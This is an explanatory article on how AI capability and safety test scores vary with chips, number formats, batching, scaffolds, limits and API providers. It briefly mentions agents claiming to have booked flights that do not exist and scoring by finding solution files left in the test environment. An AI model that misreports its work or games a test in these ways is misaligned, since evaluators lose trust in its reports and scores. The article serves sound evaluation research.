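# How AI capability and safety test results depend on hardware, inference software and scaffolding

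## What a test score describes

Developers, government institutes and independent research groups test AI language models by giving them a fixed set of tasks and counting how many they solve. The tasks and their marking rules make up a benchmark, and the share of tasks solved is the pass rate. Buyers use pass rates to choose products, researchers use them to track progress, and safety teams use them to judge, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. Older benchmarks consist mostly of single questions with single answers. Many newer ones are agentic, meaning that the model works over many turns, issuing commands, receiving the results and trying again, before a program checks the final state of the machine.

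A model cannot take such a test alone, because in the strict sense it is only the trained weights, a very large file of numbers. Somebody has to load the file onto chips, write a program that supplies the task and carries out the model's commands, provide a computer for it to work on, and limit how long it can work. A score describes the *configuration*, which is the weights together with these choices.

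### One task from prompt to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives an example of a coding task in which the agent must find and fix a flaw that lets people log in to a web application with an empty password. According to *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), in the benchmark Terminal-Bench the agent gets an instruction in English and a sandbox, meaning a computer sealed off from the rest of the system. The agent cannot see the tests that will decide whether it succeeded.

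The sandbox is the *execution environment*. Before the model starts, the tester launches a container or virtual machine holding a copy of the application's code. This environment has a certain number of processor cores and amount of memory, and it may or may not have network access. If it has too little memory to run the application, the agent's commands will crash no matter how good its repair is.

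Next the *scaffold*, the program around the model, builds the first prompt. It combines the task description with general instructions and a list of tools for actions such as opening a file, editing it or running a command. These prompts vary widely. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a benchmark prompt of about 200 words, which specifies only the output format, with a general-purpose scaffold's prompt of about 2,000 words, which includes worked examples and a procedure for planning and replanning.

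The prompt then goes to the *inference stack*, which consists of the chips, numerical formats and serving software that compute the model's outputs. The software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the chips use the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most likely token. If the arithmetic were exact, the weights would determine the probabilities for a given text, but chips work with limited precision, and the company running the stack may also have compressed the weights or capped the output length.

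The model returns text, which should contain a command to open the file with the login code. The scaffold has to extract that command, which might contain a stray comma. Zhu and colleagues point out that a strict parser records such an error as a failed tool call, while a permissive one repairs the call and continues, so the same output leads to a failure under one scaffold and possibly a success under the other.

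After the command runs, the scaffold adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back to the model for the next turn. After many turns, the history may exceed the amount of text the model can process at once. Some scaffolds then drop the oldest part, some replace it with a summary, and some store it for later retrieval. An agent that found the faulty line on turn 3 may no longer have it in the history by turn 60.

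The work stops when the model's output marks the task as finished or when the run reaches one of its *limits*, which may be on tokens, turns, money or time. Reasoning effort, a setting for how much reasoning a model produces before it answers, belongs with the limits because it also controls how much computation goes into a task.

The *scorer* comes last. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, the scorer runs two groups of tests. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass. For the login flaw, the first group would check that the application rejects an empty password, and the second would check that everyone else can still log in. Anthropic stresses that the scorer should check the outcome, not what the agent claims, because a flight-booking agent can announce that it has booked a flight when the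 database holds no reservation. If each task gets one attempt, the share solved is also called pass@1.

Many papers write only "harness", which can mean either the scaffold or the infrastructure that starts, records and scores the runs. Anthropic calls the first an "agent harness" and the second an "evaluation harness". Two testers who both report "the same harness" may therefore have held different things constant.

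### The score as a function

The walk through the login task can be put in one line:

score = B(model, stack, scaffold, environment, limits)

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses B(M, H) for the score of model M under harness H. The longer form differs only in listing more of what surrounds the model. The tasks and the scorer are not in the brackets because they define B, so changing the hidden tests changes B even if the benchmark keeps its name.

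Published tables usually give only the first argument. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 public results and found that 96.5% of their combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the run. For agentic benchmarks, the limits were always missing. The collection relies on automatic converters and copies of leaderboards, so some of the missing settings may be in technical reports, but a reader with only the table would not have them.

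Gorinova and colleagues, who work at a company that sells tools for coding agents, conclude that two such entries compare two systems rather than two models. They want leaderboards to require the scaffold version, an exact identifier of the environment and the dataset version alongside the model's name. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recommends much the same, and says testers should report task performance, resource use and safety outcomes for each combination of model and harness.

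The omission matters more for some tasks than for others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, finds that prompt wording typically has little effect when modern reasoning models answer simple multiple-choice questions. Zhang and colleagues confine their argument to long tasks and models of comparable strength, where changing the scaffold can move a score by more than the gap between leading models.

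### Three questions, three configurations

The right configuration depends on the purpose of the test, and official guidance now starts there. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces draft guidelines from the US standards institute NIST, lists defining objectives before running the tests. *Best Practice* (2026), written for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, treats the purpose as shaping every later decision.

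A researcher who wants to know which of two models is better should keep everything else the same, so she runs both under a *common scaffold*, on identical machines and with equal limits. Zhu and colleagues compare this to a wind tunnel, where engineers fix the air's density, temperature and speed so that only the shape of the wing varies. The tunnel does not reproduce real flight, but engineers can still use it to compare wings.

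The analogy is not exact, because no scaffold is as neutral as air. Zhang and colleagues accept a common scaffold as a valid method but note that any fixed scaffold contains design choices that suit some models better than others, so the ranking holds only under that scaffold. When two developers serve their models only on their own chips, the researcher cannot equalise the stacks and can only record which ones she used.

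A safety team that wants to know the most a model could do looks for the best scaffold available, adapts the prompts to the model, tries to reduce refusals and sets generous limits, because someone planning a cyberattack has no reason to stick to a common scaffold. This work is called *elicitation*. According to Epoch AI, a standardised scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but assessing frontier capability calls for leading products such as Claude Code, though the results are harder to reproduce. Solving a task shows that the model can do it, provided the agent did not find a shortcut, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better scaffold might have succeeded. The score is therefore closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what the model can do, and the difference between the score and the model's full capability is called the elicitation gap.

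A bank that is about to install a customer-service assistant and wants to know how it will behave in use should test the deployed configuration, with the system prompt, tools, safeguards, provider and limits that its customers will meet. If the bank improves the setup only for the test, the results will no longer show how the assistant will behave in use. Finished products are also poorly suited to comparing models, because vendors tune their agents around their own model. Zhu and colleagues argue that testing a competitor's model inside such an agent mainly measures how well it tolerates a system built for another model.

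How to count successes depends on the question being asked. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task and gets three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic calls these quantities pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k is relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while pass^k is relevant to a bank's customers, who expect its assistant to work every time.

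Zhang and colleagues complain that readers treat one published number as a fact about the model, a sign of progress in the field, and a forecast of how an agent will perform in deployment. In their view, only the forecast is well defined, because a deployed agent is a model and a scaffold together. Even then, the deployed agent must be the same one that was tested.

### Noise and bias

Suppose an agent solves 250 of 500 tasks. A pass rate of 50% is an estimate, and its standard error gives the typical size of its chance error. With p for the pass rate and n for the number of tasks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

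standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, here from 45.6% to 54.4%. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

The formula treats the 500 tasks as a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and it combines two sources of randomness. A different draw might have contained easier bugs, and the same agent may fix a bug on one run and fail on the next because the stack picks tokens at random. Repeated runs average out only the second source. Miller works through a case in which the agent's chance of success is spread evenly across the tasks, from 0 to 1. The variance per task is then 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the choice of tasks and 1/6 from the randomness of the runs. With K runs per task, the 1/6 shrinks to 1/(6K) and the 1/12 stays the same. For the 500 tasks,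 running each one four times lowers the standard error from 2.2 percentage points to 1.6, and no number of runs brings it below 1.3. Someone who cares only about these 500 tasks can ignore the 1/12, and enough runs would then remove nearly all the noise.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce the variance between runs, because this changes the behaviour under test. In one of his examples, it removes that variance but triples the variance between questions. Outputs can still differ at temperature zero because of effects such as the provider's batching of requests.

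Tasks that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that the standard error was about three times as large when it accounted for this grouping. Bugs from a single code repository may form such groups too.

Comparisons are noisier than single scores. If two agents each score near 50% on separate draws of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 2.2, or about 3.2 points, and a gap of less than roughly 6 points could be due to chance. Running both agents on the same tasks helps, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.2 points and the threshold to about 4.4. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations,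 criticizes the field for largely reporting scores without error bars, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) observes that most papers on agents rely on a single run per task.

*Bias* is error that repeating a test does not reduce. The strict parser rejects the stray comma on every run, a provider that cuts off long answers does so every time, and a hidden test that expects a file in a location the instructions don't mention will always fail a correct solution. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is most likely at fault. Bias can also raise a score, as when an agent finds a solution file left in the environment. In each case, more runs produce a narrower interval around the wrong number. The interval doesn't reveal the bias, so the tester has to read the transcripts or change the configuration and see how the results change.

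Whether a test setting counts as bias also depends on what the test is meant to measure. A ten-minute time limit biases an estimate of the most a model could do. But if a product has a ten-minute limit, a test of that product should have the same limit, and removing it would bias the result.

Bias may change a score without changing a ranking. For example, model A might score 60% and model B 52% under a tight time limit. If the limit lowers each score by 5 points, A is still ahead without it, and a researcher choosing the stronger model would still choose correctly. But a safety team that has to act when a model passes 55% would wrongly conclude that B falls short, because B would score 57% without the limit. If B works through problems at greater length, the limit might instead lower its score by 12 points and A's by only 2, so that B would lead by 64% to 62% without it. The published scores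 are the same in both cases, so the tester has to run both models again with more time to find out which case applies.

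## Hardware, number formats and batch size

At temperature zero, the serving software always takes the most likely next token, a procedure called greedy decoding. Although nothing in this procedure is random, the same weights and prompt often give different text on different machines, because chips round their arithmetic and the rounding varies between setups.

### Why the order of addition matters

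BF16, a common 16-bit format for running language models, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can therefore represent only the even numbers. If a chip adds 1 to 256, the exact answer, 257, lies midway between two numbers that the format can hold, and the standard tie rule returns 256. The result of adding 256, 1 and 1 then depends on where the chip starts:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

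256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

FP16, which has three more digits, and FP32, which has sixteen more, both give 258 either way. They round too, but much further down.

To produce one token, a model computes an enormous number of sums, many with thousands of terms. A chip splits each long sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and combines the partial totals. Chips usually hold the running totals at higher precision than BF16 and round afterwards, so the errors are far smaller than in the example. But splitting a sum differently still gives a slightly different result, which feeds into every later layer of the model.

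How a sum is split depends first on the type of chip. Software libraries contain many *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation such as a matrix multiplication, and select the one expected to run fastest on the chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, applied a common speed rule to one multiplication on three Nvidia chips. The rule cut the sum into 2 pieces on an A100, 8 on an L40S and 16 on an H100, because the chips have different numbers of processing units. The chips' matrix units, called tensor cores, also round differently between generations, in ways that Nvidia does not document.

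The number of chips matters because, when a model is split across several chips, each one computes part of each sum, so two chips group the terms differently from four. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that token probabilities generally varied more on four L40S chips than on two, though A100s showed no clear pattern.

Batch size is the cause of varying results that a tester is least likely to notice. A server processes several requests at once to make better use of the chip, and kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a short program repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and gets the same bits every time. The load on a server, however, changes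 with the number of other people using it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the post's conclusion that this varying load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent output, on CPUs and Google's TPU chips as well as on GPUs. A stack has *batch invariance* if a request gets bit-identical outputs regardless of how many others share its batch, and most stacks lack it.

Even a restart can change results. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) restarted the serving program vLLM with identical settings, and up to 22 of 2,400 multiple-choice decisions changed. One possible reason is that some software times several kernels at start-up and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a single A100, the kernel selected changed for one of nine matrix shapes.

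### From a rounding error to a different text

Usually the leading token is far enough ahead for rounding to make no difference, but Yuan and colleagues show a case where it wasn't. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. After that, the model was continuing two different texts, and nothing in the process makes them converge again.

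Cooper and colleagues measured how often this should happen. They express the lead of the top token in nats, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two highest probabilities, so a lead of 0.1 nats means that the top token is about 10% more likely than the runner-up. About 1% of positions were that close. Moving a BF16 model to another type of chip shifted the lead by a median of 0.063 nats. With about 0.1 near-ties per nat, which is within the range they report, the chance that any one token flips is roughly

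p ≈ ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.003

The formula includes a factor of one half because only a shift towards the runner-up can cause a flip. Over L tokens, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − (1 − p)^L, which is 26% for a 100-token answer and 95% for a 1,000-token answer. The paper's fuller version of this calculation typically predicted 1.5 times the measured rates, which is close for such a simple model. In the paper's BF16 runs, at least one pair of chips produced different texts for between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and test.

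Long answers are therefore much more exposed to this variation than short ones, and the type of chip may matter less than expected. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran test questions 50 times alongside other questions on three Nvidia chips and on Huawei's Ascend 910, which earlier studies had left out. Token probabilities varied by nearly the same amount on all four chips and in all four main models. They varied most between 0.1 and 0.9 and very little near 0 and 1, because the formula that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities flattens out at both ends. These figures describe variation within each chip, so they don't show how often an Ascend and an Nvidia chip would produce different results.

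The two studies conflict on batch size. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, and Yuan and colleagues found less. However, Fu's group varied what else was in the batch on a single chip, while Yuan's group compared types and numbers of chips at a given batch size. Neither result is a good reason to treat any particular batch size as safe.

### How far scores move

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 settings, covering every combination of two chip types (L40S and A100), two chip counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They used greedy decoding throughout and ran each setting in BF16, FP16 and FP32. The most striking results came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on the 30 competition problems of AIME 2024.

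The abstract reports up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in output length. The tables show that both figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst settings was wider. Across the 12 settings, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The output text differed between settings for all 30 problems in BF16, diverging after 46 tokens on average, and for none in FP32.

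Nine points on a test of 30 problems is about three problems. If every answer were a coin toss, the standard deviation would be √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, so changing the hardware varied the scores about as much as drawing new random answers would have. The same model's scores varied much less on tests with more problems, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. For the two models that answer without long reasoning, the standard deviation was below 2 points even on AIME. The experiments included no large models, so the figures may not apply to today's leading systems.

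The authors also tested random sampling, averaging 16 or 64 attempts per AIME problem. With 16 attempts in BF16, the reasoning model's average still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six settings, which they attribute largely to limited precision. That seems too strong, because ordinary sampling would by itself give about 1.9 points if the chance of success is spread evenly across the problems, as in Miller's example. With 64 attempts, the standard deviation fell to 0.4 in BF16 and was higher in FP32, at 0.7. Once a tester averages over random samples, higher precision does little to reduce the remaining variation.

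### Run-to-run variation in agents

Agents write much longer texts than a model answering a maths problem, and each command they issue can change what they do next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The runs cover three models in two scaffolds, at temperature zero and at each model's usual temperature, with ten passes through the tasks for each combination. The best and worst of ten passes with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and several exceeded 1.5 at temperature zero.

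The range of ten passes overstates how much two published scores are likely to differ by chance. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two passes picked at random typically differ by about 2.1 points (√2 × 1.5), which is still as large as many of the improvements that papers report.

At temperature zero there is no random sampling, so differences between runs come from the inference stack or from the execution environment, where a tool may time out or return its results in another order. The experiment does not separate these two sources, so the temperature-zero figures are only an upper limit on the effect of rounding. However, there is evidence that rounding usually causes the first divergence. When two temperature-zero runs of Qwen3-32B diverged in the simpler scaffold, the median split came at token 32, probably before the agent had issued any command. In one pair of runs on a bug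 in the web framework Django, the reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with a plan to "search" for a class and the other with a plan to "check" the source code. The first run edited the wrong place and failed. The second searched more widely and passed.

At ordinary temperatures, random sampling makes runs diverge sooner, at a median of token 5 for the model DeepSWE-preview, compared with token 56 at temperature zero. Removing the sampling did not reduce the total variance, as it should have if sampling and rounding each contributed a fixed share. Any early difference seems to be enough to produce the full spread, so it makes little sense to assign rounding a percentage. Rounding can account for up to all of the variation at temperature zero, but eliminating rounding differences at ordinary temperatures would probably leave the spread about the same.

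Rounding is also a poor explanation for a large change in the average score. In the same scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero, an 11-point gap that is far outside the noise. A tester who chose temperature zero to make runs reproducible would have lowered the model's score by about a third, and the runs still would not have been reproducible.

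Other changes can look like hardware noise. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) lists databases that update between runs, tools that fail and providers that change their backend. Cooper and colleagues found that the prompt template of Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so runs on either side of midnight received different prompts. As a result, up to 37.6% of problems diverged between chips when they would otherwise have agreed.

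### Remedies and their costs

Averaging repeated runs of a test reduces run-to-run variation from every source, including sampling and the environment, but it takes four runs to cut a standard deviation of 1.5 points to 0.75.

Computing in FP32 makes flips rare, but according to Yuan and colleagues it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before use, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, LayerCast cut the share of problems that diverged between chips to 0.51% or less. Results can still diverge because each chip adds numbers in its own order, and FP32 makes the resulting differences small but doesn't remove them.

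Batch-invariant kernels, which Thinking Machines Lab released in 2025 and the serving program SGLang has since adopted, add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Cooper and colleagues put the slowdown at about 20% for matrix multiplication. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the reported time for a whole job is 42 seconds instead of 26. The kernels make results consistent on one kind of chip, but results can still differ between chip generations.

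Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of addition from the shape of the matrices alone. It also avoids tensor cores in favour of the chip's general arithmetic units, whose rounding follows a published standard. With these changes, the linear layers, which do most of a model's arithmetic, gave bit-identical results on the A100, L40S and H100. In full runs of three models on four tests, only one problem still diverged. Cooper and colleagues traced the divergence to the attention step, which ReproFuse leaves to the ordinary kernels. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but at the matrix sizes typical of text generation, its multiplications took 2.4 times as long as they would have on tensor cores. The end-to-end tests used single Nvidia chips and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and bit-identical results across manufacturers remain an open problem.

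None of these kernels makes a score more accurate. A deterministic run of 30 problems gives the same score every time, but that score is still one sample from a wide distribution, and a harmless rewording of the prompt would produce another. Determinism is worth paying for when someone has to replay a particular run, for example to find a bug or audit a decision. For estimating a pass rate, spending the same money on repeated runs is usually more useful.

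### Quantisation is a different kind of effect

Rounding noise can push a near-tie either way, but any loss of capability from *quantisation* is systematic. Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory and time, and every run then uses the same less precise weights.

Running a model in an 8-bit format usually lowers its benchmark scores only slightly. *K2-Horizon* (2026) compares the 8-bit format FP8 with BF16, using the developers' own measurements. A model with 32 billion parameters had almost the same average over seven benchmarks in both formats (89.6 against 89.5), and one with 375 billion stayed within 0.7 points on every benchmark, but one with 7 billion lost 1.2 points on average. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that FP8 retained 99.93% of the median benchmark score.

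Four bits allow only 16 different values. Nvidia's NVFP4 format partly compensates by giving every group of 16 numbers its own scale factor, and the Beam developers report a recovery of 98.98% with it. Smaller models seem to lose more accuracy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B lost 3.8 points on GSM8K's school maths problems and 1.3 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. The maths loss is about twice the reported spread between seeds, while the MMLU loss is no bigger than that spread. Extra training can recover part of the loss. *QUASAR* (2026) reports an average of 68.6% for Qwen3-8B in BF16 and, after training that accounts for the 4-bit format, 67.1% or 67.6% depending on the method.

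A small test can easily miss losses of this size. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) reports eleven comparisons on older models, in which 4-bit weights changed scores by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Scores on different subsets of the same benchmark varied more, by 3.4 to 6.4 points. A quantisation test should therefore run the original and quantised versions on the same questions.

Blagojevich and Sunderland compared the effects of noise and quantisation on two models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, that pick one option from a fixed list. Noise from restarts and from different serving programs, batch sizes and kernels changed between 0 and 0.92% of 2,400 decisions. The 8-bit formats changed 0.88% to 2.12%, and the 4-bit formats 3.50% to 5.79%. The 4-bit formats therefore changed more decisions than any source of noise, while the mildest 8-bit format changed about as many as the noisiest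 restarts. Each decision was a single step, but errors can accumulate in a long chain of reasoning, as *ReSET* (2026) points out. The K2-Horizon developers also caution that their short benchmarks do not establish accuracy on very long inputs. Quantisation may therefore affect an agent more than these figures suggest.

Accuracy can hide much of the change. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the larger model got only six fewer right than the original. Behind that difference, 436 answers had become wrong and 430 had become right. Someone who wants to know the model's capability can ignore this, but a company whose customers rely on particular answers can't. (Refusals and other safety behaviour need tests of their own, which a later section covers.)

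### Telling noise from a hardware effect

Suppose a laboratory moves a coding benchmark from A100s to H100s and the score falls from 50% to 48%. Here is how a tester can find out whether the change of chips caused the drop.

1. Compare everything else first. The prompts should match token for token, including any date, and so should the number format, the output limit and the software version. The serving program deserves particular care: Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a 2026 study by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr in which changing only this program moved scores by up to 16.6 points.

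2. Run the old setup against itself, with server restarts and normal load, and calculate the standard deviation σ of the scores. Ten runs give σ to within about a quarter of its value.

3. Choose the smallest difference Δ that would change a decision. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each setup needs

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/Δ)² runs.

4. Run both setups n times on the same tasks, alternating between them so that a change in a tool or a website affects both. The standard error of the difference between the averages is σ × √(2/n), and a difference of more than about twice that is unlikely to be noise.

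*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives the number of runs per setup for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in its experiments:

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The smallest entries assume that the tester already knows σ. For the laboratory's 2-point drop, with σ at 1.5 points, nine runs on each type of chip would be enough. The standard error would then be 0.7 points, so an average gap of 1.8 points would count as real. With three runs each, the standard error would be 1.2 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Small tests are impractical for this purpose because, with σ at 9 points, as on AIME, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 140 runs per setup.

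If the budget allows only one run on each, the tester can count the tasks whose result changed. Noise should turn about as many passes into failures as failures into passes, and the difference between the two counts has a standard error of roughly the square root of their sum. The larger model in Blagojevich and Sunderland's test lost 436 correct answers and gained 430, a difference of 6 with a standard error of 29, which is no evidence of a loss in accuracy. In the same 4-bit format, the smaller model lost 527 and gained 413. That difference is 3.7 standard errors, so the loss is almost certainly real, though it is less than 0.4 points.

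If a gap between chips remains after this test, the next step is to run both setups in FP32. If the gap closes, low-precision arithmetic caused it. If not, the more likely causes are a difference that the first step missed or a fault in the serving software.

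## Checking that a provider serves the intended model

A tester who runs a model on her own server can look up its number format, software version and limits. Most testers instead rent access through an API, an interface for sending prompts over the internet to a company that hosts the model, and they see little besides the text that comes back. One provider's service for one model is called an endpoint. When a model's weights are public, a dozen companies may sell access to it under the same name, and its scores can differ between their endpoints by far more than rounding or mild quantisation would explain.

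### What lies between a request and the weights

A request starts in the tester's own program, where a client library puts the prompt and settings into the format the API requires. It may then pass through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which offers many providers through one account and picks one for each request. At the provider, a chat template turns the conversation into a single text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and where each tool call starts and ends. A serving engine such as vLLM then generates the answer, up to the output limit.

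| Layer | Typical fault | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Client library | Leaves out a feature that the model relies on, such as sending its earlier reasoning back to it | Scores on multi-turn tasks fall short of the developer's |
| Aggregator | Drops a setting, or switches provider when the chosen one is busy | Low and high reasoning effort give the same score, or results jump within a run |
| Chat template | Omits or garbles a marker | Ordinary text appears where the model should call a tool |
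| Serving engine | Applies its own defaults or ignores a setting | Answers are much shorter or longer than in a reference run |
| Output limit | Stops answers early | Answers break off, mostly on hard questions |
| Quantisation | Costs some accuracy on every run | A small deficit persists however often the tester repeats the run |
| Chips and compiler | Round differently or, rarely, compute something wrong | Text varies at temperature zero, or stray characters appear |

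The client library can substantially affect test results. MiniMax, a developer cited by Epoch AI, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and the Chat Completions format that nearly every provider supports. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. Both companies have an interest in steering customers to their own interfaces, but a tester can check these claims by running the same tasks through both interfaces.

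*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) measured the 16.6-point effect of the serving engine by running five models on one H100 chip with greedy decoding, identical prompts and one request at a time. The gap came from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference library and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers. Both scores were the same on every repeat, so the gap was a systematic bias rather than random noise. Ollama accounts for most of it. Among the other engines, the same model's scores varied by 4.9 points and those of the other four models by less than half a point. The paper traces part of the variation to each engine's default rules for adjusting token probabilities, which a tester who knows about them can override.

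### How much providers differ

In December 2025, Epoch AI ran five open models (gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2) on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, changing only the provider and averaging four runs for each. Every model's score differed between providers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a chart in which GLM-4.6 scored about 80% at the best providers and less than 40% at the worst.

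Chance can't produce a gap that large. Epoch also varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on the same questions and got averages between 74% and 80%. That six-point difference is only 12 questions. It was not statistically significant, and repeats of a single setup varied about as much. When four runs are averaged, randomness between runs contributes a standard error of at most 1.5 points, so two equally good providers should rarely differ by more than about 4 points.

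Most of the causes were mundane. Some providers, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, rejected requests because the tester had exceeded a rate limit. Others returned empty or cut-off answers, or enforced lower output limits than they advertised. For gpt-oss, the reasoning setting did not reach Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. The route to a provider also mattered. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% when Epoch called Fireworks directly, but Fireworks was among the providers that gave rate-limit errors and cut-off answers when called through OpenRouter.

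Epoch's scoring rule enlarged the differences. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and, if it still failed, counted it as a wrong answer. If a provider rejects a quarter of all requests even after retries, a model that answers 80% of the remaining questions correctly scores 60%. Epoch considers this rule sensible for studying providers but does not use it for its published scores. For those, it makes sure that no errors remain before reporting a result, except in pathological cases. Rerunning failed questions is also better than dropping them, because timeouts tend to hit the questions that need the longest answers. Neither counting failures as wrong nor rerunning them helps with a cut-off answer or an ignored setting if the API reports the request as a success.

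Providers also served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. When a new model is released, the software that serves it often has faults, and the scores that attract the most attention come out while providers are still fixing them.

Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reproduces an August 2025 comparison by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times at each host on the AIME 2025 maths problems. The median score was 93.3% at the best hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells compressed models. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting and treated every request as medium effort. By 20 August, Azure's score had risen to 93.3%.

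Artificial Analysis (2026) turned the comparison into a regular index in August 2026. It runs the official weights on its own chips as a reference and reports each endpoint's score as a percentage of the reference score. Some endpoints still fall far below the reference. On a test of tool calling, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints had raw scores of 22%, compared with 37% for the reference. The GLM-5.2 endpoints with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on hard academic questions. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints, however, matched their reference. Artificial Analysis chose its questions to separate good endpoints from bad ones, so the gaps on an ordinary benchmark may be smaller.

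An endpoint's precision should be compared with the precision that the model's developer recommends, which can be as low as 4-bit. In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, the reference for gpt-oss-120b uses a 4-bit format for most of the model, because that is its native precision. An endpoint that the index lists as "within range" may still be slightly worse than the reference. The tool-calling test has only three repeats, so its 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96, which is wide enough that a modest loss of accuracy could go undetected.

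### Faults in a developer's own service

The developer's own API can degrade too, so it is an imperfect standard for judging other providers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and early September 2025. Anthropic serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, both directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

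A routing error sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for prompts of up to a million tokens. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in load balancing. A separate misconfiguration on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. The hardest fault to find was in a compiler for TPUs. To save time, the serving software used an approximate search for the most likely tokens, and at certain batch sizes the compiled search could drop the most likely token. Whether this happened also depended on which operations ran before or after the search, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

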